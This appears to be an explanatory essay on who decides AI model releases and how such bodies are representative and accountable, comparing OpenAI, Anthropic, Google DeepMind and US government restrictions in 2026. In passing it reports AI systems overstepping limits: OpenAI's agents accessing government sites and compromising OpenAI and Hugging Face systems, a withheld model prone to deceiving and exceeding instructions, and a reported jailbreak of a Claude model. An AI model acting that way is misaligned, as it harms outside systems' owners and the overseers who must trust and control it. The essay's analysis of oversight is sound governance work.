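# Representativeness and accountability in bodies that decide on AI deployment

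## What do representativeness and accountability mean for bodies that decide on AI deployment?

Companies that build artificial intelligence decide whether to release a new model to the public, keep it internal or withdraw it from the market, and governments sometimes take part. Most of the people affected by these decisions have no say in them. Critics of this arrangement tend to want decision-making bodies to be representative, meaning that their members speak for the people outside them, and accountable, meaning that someone answers for the decision afterwards. A body can have either quality without the other, and improving one sometimes damages the other.

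Many people might claim a say in a decision like the one OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made in September 2026. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh Astra's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model scored poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model does what people intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

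The researchers who ran those tests had an obvious claim to be heard. So did customers who wanted a more persistent assistant and the operators of websites that such an assistant might enter uninvited, since OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had accessed government sites without authorisation. Jackson thought the decision was right but that a private company should not have been the one to make it. Other outsiders gave similar views in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), though they had no means of checking the decision they endorsed. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but asked for independent oversight and for some way to learn how companies reach such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, also approved but noted that the published information did not show how likely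 this model was to cause harm.

### What counts as a deployment decision

A deployment decision is a decision to release, restrict, delay or withdraw an AI model, including for use inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at the two companies over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, or even whether to train new ones. A model can cause harm outside the company even if it is never released. Mills traces the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company's responsibility starts in training. A board with authority only over public launches would have had no say over the models behind that break-in.

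The definition may need to reach back to decisions made well before release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. This is a fair point, but it creates a difficulty for a broad board, because nobody can convene thirty outside members hundreds of times per model. Such a board could realistically vote on only a handful of these choices, and by then other people would have narrowed its options.

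### Five roles around one decision

"Having a say" can mean at least five different roles, and much of the argument over who should have a say comes from treating these roles as the same.

Some people supply evidence, as OpenAI's testers did for Astra. Others give their views as members of a consultative body, which the people in charge may follow or ignore. A third role belongs to the deciding body, the person or group whose decision takes effect. Jain explained the Astra decision in public, which does not establish that she took it. (How companies arrange this internally is a subject of its own.)

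Stop authority is the power to halt a release or a running system. Rosenbacke and colleagues strictly separate it from the power to recommend a halt. They illustrate it with a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, without that station having to persuade anyone. As far as they could see, no leading AI laboratory had described who outside the company had stop authority.

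The fifth role is hearing appeals. A researcher whose warning the decision-makers overrode, or a company that a regulator refused, needs someone else who can review the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar, a written procedure for taking a concern from a named senior person to the company's board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

Supplying evidence about a model and deciding whether to release it call for different numbers of people. A thousand users can report how the model behaves without making it harder to identify who approved the release, but it becomes much harder if all of them vote on the decision.

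### Representative of whom?

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin set out the usual vocabulary in her 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which distinguishes several "views" of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises these views and the test for each.

On the descriptive view, representatives resemble the people they stand for in interests, appearance or experience, and are judged by how accurate that resemblance is. On the substantive view, representatives act for people, and are judged by whether the policies they advance serve those people's best interests. The formalistic view concerns a representative's institutional position, meaning how she got the job (authorisation) and whether constituents can punish or remove her. It offers no standard for how well she behaves in the job. On Pitkin's symbolic view, representation depends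 on whether the represented accept someone as standing for them.

A representative can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. Suppose a standards body fills a seat by picking a ChatGPT user at random. She resembles other users, but none of them chose her, and she may not know enough about alignment testing to protect their interests. A digital rights charity might protect those interests well even if no user had authorised it. According to the encyclopedia, charities, companies and international networks now regularly speak for people without being elected. An elected senator does have authorisation, but only from the voters of one state.

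Calling a board "representative" doesn't specify in what sense it is representative or whom it represents. The second question is harder for AI. Astra's persistence was a benefit to the customer who set it a task but a risk to the owner of any system it might enter along the way. With only one seat for "the public", a single member would have to deal with that conflict, and nobody else would see it. The encyclopedia also lists what is left out as one component of any act of representation. A body with a fixed number of seats will always leave someone out, but its founders can at least state who is left out.

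### Accountable to whom?

Accountability has an even looser everyday meaning, close to "good governance". Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Under this definition, neither transparency nor consultation amounts to accountability. Publishing test results is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Consultation, however wide, gathers views before a decision, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense comes after it. A company that surveyed fifty thousand people before a launch but explained nothing afterwards would not have accounted to anyone. Bovens criticises the European Commission for blurring this distinction in its plans to involve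 more stakeholders in European policy.

For Bovens, the consequences can include a fine, a minister's resignation, a forum's veto or a ruined public reputation, and they only need to be possible. If no consequences are possible, only answerability remains, a duty to explain to people who have no power to act on the explanation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the term differently, treating answerability as the first step of accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the distinction to their main proposal, a written record naming a person for every consequential decision. They write that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

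The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, observes that sanctions often fail and argues that it can be more efficient to choose representatives who already want what their constituents want. These representatives would still explain their decisions, as the US Supreme Court does in its written opinions, but sanctions would play only a small part. Her model works only where representatives and constituents already share objectives. That is in doubt at AI companies, where employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Careful selection is still worthwhile there, but it looks like a weak substitute for sanctions.

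The forum matters as much as the actor. Bovens lists at least five kinds that public bodies face:

- elected representatives, voters and the media
- courts
- auditors and inspectors
- professional peers
- interest groups and other stakeholders

Different accountability forums ask for different information and judge by different standards, which Mark Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Private companies also face their customers, a forum that *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) considers. Customers can punish a developer by refusing to deal with it, although they often lack good information about how the AI works. Someone whose website an AI agent has broken into may not be a customer, and so would have no business to withdraw.

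By this standard, the explanation for Astra provided weak, informal accountability. Reporters could question Jain's statement and the company's reputation could suffer, but reporters could not demand the test results. That limit mattered little when the company chose caution, but it would matter far more after a release that went wrong.

### The problem of many hands

Even a powerful forum needs someone to question, and Thompson (1980) gave the classic account of why that person can be hard to find. Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, so it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result, which is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes the conduct of large organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", in which people join, add a rule, and leave before anyone discovers that the rule was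 bad.

Training and releasing a frontier model fits the pattern closely. One engineer filters the training data, another sets the pass mark for a test, a manager classes an odd result as minor, and an executive approves the launch based on a summary. If harm follows, each of them contributed to it, but no single contribution looks proportionate to the damage.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that individuals can still be responsible for what happens in organisations. On the standard view, a person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped cause it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. People in organisations can deny that they caused an outcome by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then no one is responsible. He therefore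 counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. Ignorance of the exact mistake does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

Thompson concedes that this only goes so far, because the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's identifiable faults. He proposes that an organisation name particular people in advance to oversee its structure and correct it, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. These overseers have to be independent and well informed, but he admits that the two requirements can conflict, since the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. He also notes the irony of adding people to solve a problem caused partly by the number of people involved. The larger cause is that no one has defined what each person must answer for.

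Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose a decision owner, a named person who has authority over a decision and must answer for it afterwards. They want a named person so that responsibility for decisions is not lost in committees, but they say this person should not take the blame for a whole institution's failure.

### Why the two aims collide, and how to separate them

Adding members to make a deciding body more representative means that more people share responsibility for each decision. It also means that the body answers to more groups, because each new member has a constituency with its own idea of a good decision. After a bad release, the consumer member can tell consumers that she argued for delay, and the industry member can tell companies that he relied on the experts. Both accounts may be true, yet neither member takes responsibility for the release. Experiments would be needed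 to show whether people who share a decision also feel less responsible for it, but either way, a forum that holds the body to account will find it harder to determine who is responsible.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, who noted a likely trade-off between broad participation and operational effectiveness. A highly participatory process may gain legitimacy, but consensus is harder to reach and participants have openings to apply strategic pressure. A small specialist body may get more done but struggle to win trust or obtain the information it needs. The workshop participants pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent, and said its consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates.

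This is expert judgement from one meeting, which discussed who should build and oversee estimates of AI risk, a different question from who should approve a release. "Operational effectiveness" also differs from accountability, since a small body can work quickly and answer to nobody. The remark about information is the most useful part because it gives a practical reason for wider participation, apart from fairness. People whom a body shuts out may not tell it what they know.

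The conflict between representativeness and accountability is partly avoidable, because a body's founders make several choices that people often treat as one. They choose how many members the body has, where those members come from, what decision rule turns their votes into an outcome, and whether any one person is responsible for the result.

Small bodies can be representative. The commission that Congress created to investigate the attacks of 11 September 2001 had ten members, drawn from both main American parties. Thompson uses it as an example of a body that declined to hold any individual responsible. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken the commission apart, so even in a body this small, political balance made it harder to assign blame. The commission also represented the two parties better than the victims' families, who were among its critics.

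An elected parliament may have hundreds of members, and voters can remove any of them. Its weakness is that voters judge a member's whole term at once and seldom a single vote the member cast.

The decision rule can provide some of the accountability that people expect from a small board. Suppose a nine-member board votes seven to two to release a model. If any one of the seven had voted no, the model would still have been released, six to three. None of their votes was pivotal, so each of them can truthfully say that the release would have happened anyway. Now suppose release requires unanimity, as in the rocket launch, and all nine agree. Every vote is then pivotal, and no member has that excuse, whatever the size of the board. The drawback is that one stubborn or self-interested member can block a sound release, which is the sort of leverage the workshop participants worried about.

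A body of any size can name one person to answer for a decision. In the Westminster system, a minister answers to parliament for a whole department, most of whose staff never appear before it. But Thompson warns that officials sometimes "take responsibility" in public and suffer no consequences. Naming a person to answer for a model's release would achieve little unless some forum could also remove that person, overrule the decision or make the company pay for the damage.

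## Who decides today whether an AI company releases a model?

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless he delegates the decision. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chief executive Dario Amodei decides together with one designated member of staff. The US government has sometimes restricted a release, but usually one or two executives decide. The advisers, directors and trustees around them have quite different powers at the two companies, and the differences become clear in a hard case.

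Suppose a company has a new model with ambiguous test results. Some testers believe it could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Others believe the safeguards would stop almost anyone who tried. A competitor already sells an about equally capable model, so holding this one back may not make the world much safer.

### The borderline model at OpenAI

The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, the group recommends which safeguards the model needs and how strong they should be. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision.

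On paper, OpenAI's framework limits the chief executive's choice. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development. But when people disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient, the advisory group gives its opinion and the chief executive decides.

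These rules date from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address new legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company considered the original framework, which its staff had largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, and was preparing another version.

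OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has a Safety and Security Committee that can overrule Altman's approval of a release. OpenAI set out the committee's powers in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general in October 2025. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. So if Altman sided with the optimistic testers, the committee could stop the release without showing that he had broken a rule.

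A promise to a state attorney general is harder to abandon than a policy the company can rewrite by itself, but it may not be permanent. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, in which it holds a 26% stake. That gives it a way to punish executives who ignore the committee. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, which weakens this check. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

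OpenAI has kept at least two committee members at some distance from the business. The chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk over three years that people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A member with those views has good reason to use any authority to stop a release, though he may not be able to use it alone.

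Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee has ever halted a release. It could have made the decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but Saachi Jain's public explanation of the delay leaves the committee's part unclear. A month earlier, executives had also been the ones to explain OpenAI's decision to pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

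Both pauses are evidence that OpenAI can stop something when its managers want to, but not that the committee can stop something against the managers' wishes, which is when such a power matters most. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They ask companies to test it under independent observation or say plainly that they have not. OpenAI could do either without revealing anything about its models.

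### The same model at Anthropic

Anthropic's experts would assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders would criticise. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July), the draft and the internal criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it.

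For an ordinary model, the two officers make their decision first, then send it with the report and the criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints most of the board. The board could presumably overrule its chief executive, as boards generally can, but the procedure does not require the officers to wait for its approval. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer to its board on releases.

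The borderline model might need further approval, because a competitor's product is part of the argument for releasing it. In what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the company argues that its own model adds relatively little to a danger that other developers have already created. If that reasoning plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

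This is a stronger check than OpenAI's committee in one respect, because inattentive or hesitant overseers do less damage under Anthropic's rule. A release at OpenAI goes ahead if the committee does nothing, whereas a release of this type at Anthropic should wait until the trustees approve the report.

But someone has to decide whether the competitor's product played a major role, and judgement calls about how to interpret the policy fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer. So the officer, whose approval would otherwise be enough, seems to have a large say in whether anyone else's approval is needed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 version, describes the trigger for this additional approval as a decision based "partly" on marginal risk. In the July text, relying partly on marginal risk only obliges Anthropic to publish extra analysis. Either Anthropic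 has narrowed the trigger since February or GovAI paraphrased it loosely.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it promises to publish a separate analysis, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions. The requirement for board and trust approval refers to the Risk Report, so it is unclear how it would apply to a release between two reports. For models used only internally, the separate analysis can come up to 30 days after the company concludes that a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

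The officers also have more discretion than they used to. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it remains free to pause at any time. Anthropic's argument about incentives is reasonable, but the change turns what was partly a rule into a judgement, so it matters more who decides.

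Anthropic gives quite a few people ways to question it. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

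Outside experts have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review in other cases and has had to approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they can't halt anything. This arrangement mostly provides answerability, since only the board and the trust can impose consequences.

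| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report |
| Is consulted | Experts inside and outside the company | Staff, and usually some outside experts |
| Decides | Chief executive or his designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Must also approve | Nobody | Board and trust, if the case depends heavily on competitors' models |
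| Can stop a release over the chief executive's objection | Safety and Security Committee | Board, through its general authority over management |
| Can demand an explanation and act on it | Foundation's board and its committee | Board and trust |

### Who chooses Anthropic's overseers

Anthropic's board has a small role in the procedure, but it can dismiss the chief executive and must approve any change to the policy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, control over the board is divided between the trust and the founders.

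Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and whose job is to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Outside the special case of marginal risk, they influence a release through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

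The founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Selling more ordinary shares to the public does not dilute that percentage. If a majority of the seven founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Since the company's listing in November 2026, investors who dislike a release can complain or sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders when a majority of the founders agree.

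*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), reports that in October 2026 the company's trust had directors in only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. They were Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan of Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors therefore had no majority, and under the company's certificate at the time the chief executive broke ties, provided he had no conflict of interest.

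Amodei might have cast the deciding vote on one of his own release decisions if the board had split evenly over it that summer. There is no sign that this happened, and the trustees could have prevented it by filling the vacant seat. But they went a long time without using their power to appoint a majority of the board, and the seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

The founders and employees also have a check on the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the trust's four directors is "designated". If the trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, sits on that committee, so she can help refer the trust's choice to a vote of people who work for her. Nasdaq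 would normally expect the committee's members to be independent directors, but the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" and exempts it, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. He is probably right about who has day-to-day influence. Still, some check on the trust is defensible, because its members serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and would otherwise answer to nobody. Employees are at least well informed about the company, although they share its financial interests. Anthropic has given up some of the trust's independence to make it a little more accountable.

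None of these bodies represents the people a release would affect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a public purpose and the interests of "those materially affected" by its conduct alongside profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. The four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. The trustees are distinguished, but Mowshowitz reasonably describes the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

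Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". As in Mansbridge's model, much depends on who is selected. Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees, which may have produced trustees who share the company's mission but also gives outsiders a reason to question the trustees' independence.

### The complaint that the trust is opaque

Selection is easier to accept when outsiders can see the terms on which the chosen people serve. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) calls Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but says it operates "in near-total opacity". Its governing agreement was not public, and shareholders had little-understood powers to override the trust. Yoshino and Lemos are not neutral, since both belong to the Oversight Board, a rival model of oversight that reviews Meta's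 decisions about what users may post, but their complaint is easy to check and others have made it independently. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a trust that can fill the board and block major decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust arrangement. Loops found nothing in the company's certificate that would let shareholders do this without the trust's consent, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The certificate also mentions a voting agreement, likewise unpublished, that the trust appears to have joined and that might bind the trustees to appoint certain directors. In the trust's favor, Loops noted that Anthropic must notify it before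 taking some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors can try to prevent them.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the charge of opacity directly, and it declined to comment for the Reuters article on its governance. In its own account of the trust, it offers the general defence that the arrangements shield trustees from financial interests and leave them independent enough to weigh the public's interests. This does not address the critics' request for disclosure. The October filing came after all three complaints and partly addressed them by disclosing the founders' share, the trust's lack of management authority and the procedure for disputes over the designated director.

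### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies on internal committees. Under the 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after a suitable "corporate governance" body judges the case for its safety adequate. In the February 2025 edition, examples of such bodies included an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. For the borderline model, a committee would approve the release, with no individual publicly identified as the decision owner.

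No outside trust or nonprofit has authority over these councils. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half the votes. Their position resembles that of Anthropic's founders, except that no trust chooses a majority of Alphabet's board.

### When people tried to use these powers

OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

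The episode tested whether directors could make an unpopular decision last. In Bovens's terms, the forum that judged the actor suffered most of the consequences itself. The episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, although Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened.

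*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier essay on the LessWrong forum, concludes that power in an AI company may not be distributed as it is on paper. This problem would be worst for Anthropic's trustees, whose purpose is to act against people with enormous financial incentives. The employee vote on the designated director may make it worse, because Anthropic's employees would have a formal ballot, at least over one seat, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten the company to get their way in 2023.

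Halting one model is a smaller step than removing a chief executive. Employees who would revolt over the firing of a popular leader might accept a two-month delay, especially if the committee published its reasons, which the 2023 board barely did. But the model most worth stopping could also be the one the company depends on for its next year of revenue. OpenAI's committee has a clearer mandate than the old board had, but there is no known case of it withstanding that sort of pressure.

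A formal veto can also fail because someone bypasses it. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had used an early version.

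The test was small, and the public evidence is limited to press reports. But it exposes a weakness that a wiser or more representative board would also have had, because Microsoft already had the model and could release it to users on its own. A veto works only if the people who operate the system cannot proceed without approval, or expect to face consequences if they do.

Overseers can also fail to act because nobody tells them about a problem. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in its internal training and evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, by which time agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The Safety and Security Committee's authority to halt a release was of little use in those weeks. The important judgement was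 an engineer's assessment of the traffic, made several levels below anyone with that authority, and it did not look like a deployment decision.

OpenAI has since changed its rules at that level so that nobody has to persuade an executive before a flagged process stops. Under the controls that eWeek described in August, the process stops if safety and research staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false alarm. The extra monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needs of the work it covers, and the rule can only stop activity that the monitoring flags.

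## Does giving the decision to a few officials make them accountable?

A small group of officials is easier to hold to account than a large one, but only if outsiders know who the officials are, what they decided and why. In the summer of 2026 the US government restricted frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each time at least one of those facts was hard to find out. There were also few ways to have the decisions reviewed.

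### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the first restriction, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Whether a model is covered depends on how good it is at hacking.

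The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models belong in that category after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. An identifiable official is responsible for that decision, but it covers only classification. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so companies formally still choose when to release their models.

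The order and its stated purpose are public, but the benchmarking process is classified, so only a small circle can read the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the order never defines a covered frontier model. The order's drafters planned to consult federal agencies and AI developers. In *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, the research institute Data & Society had objected to reports of an earlier plan because its proposed working group would include government and industry but leave out independent researchers, labour representatives, consumer advocates and state regulators.

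The order also gives no one a right they could enforce in court. This clause is standard in executive orders and does little harm in a voluntary scheme, since a company that dislikes the process can stay out of it. An essay in Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop officials who tried to turn the scheme into a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department soon used export law instead.

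### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Miami Herald reported that ignoring the letter would have risked "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

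Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the department telling one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one this broadly.

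People who objected to the decision could blame Lutnick, whereas outsiders often can't tell whom to blame for a company's decision. His reasons were much harder to find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which other companies' models could also do.

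Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. The government could have corrected the company, but it published neither the letter nor an explanation, and the public first saw the letter when Bloomberg printed it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal reasoning odd. Lutnick had cited a rule about military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, yet he restricted foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses he had in mind.

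In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports his testimony. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter does not require their approval and that this one had not gone through interagency review. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call.

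When pressed on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in another part of the department. Lutnick signed the letter, Kessler defended it and someone else had apparently assessed the model, so the problem of many hands arose even though the decision looked like one man's.

Anthropic's practical remedy was to negotiate with the department that had sent the letter. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, instead asked a federal judge on 23 June to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. US export law exempts most such decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion had some grounds for a challenge. According to Harvard Law Review, treating a chatbot's reply as an export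 of the model is "a considerable stretch", because the user never receives the underlying software.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a limited list of organisations use Mythos again. His letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and new commitments but did not elaborate on them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, a week after Legion sued, he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of a product reaching the wrong people, in an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The same official had imposed the restriction, set the terms for ending it and judged whether Anthropic had met them.

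The lack of published reasons was especially damaging because the government was already in conflict with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, and Just Security notes that some people wondered whether officials were singling it out. Lutnick may have acted purely on the evidence, but outsiders could not tell whether the decision was based on security concerns or hostility to the company.

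### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but launched a limited preview instead. OpenAI said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

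It is harder to identify who decided to restrict OpenAI's product than who restricted Fable. Formally, OpenAI restricted the product itself. Sam Altman publicly called the delay "bad news" and attributed it to a request from "the US government", which does not identify an official who could be questioned. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, describing the emerging system as opaque and "almost vibes-based".

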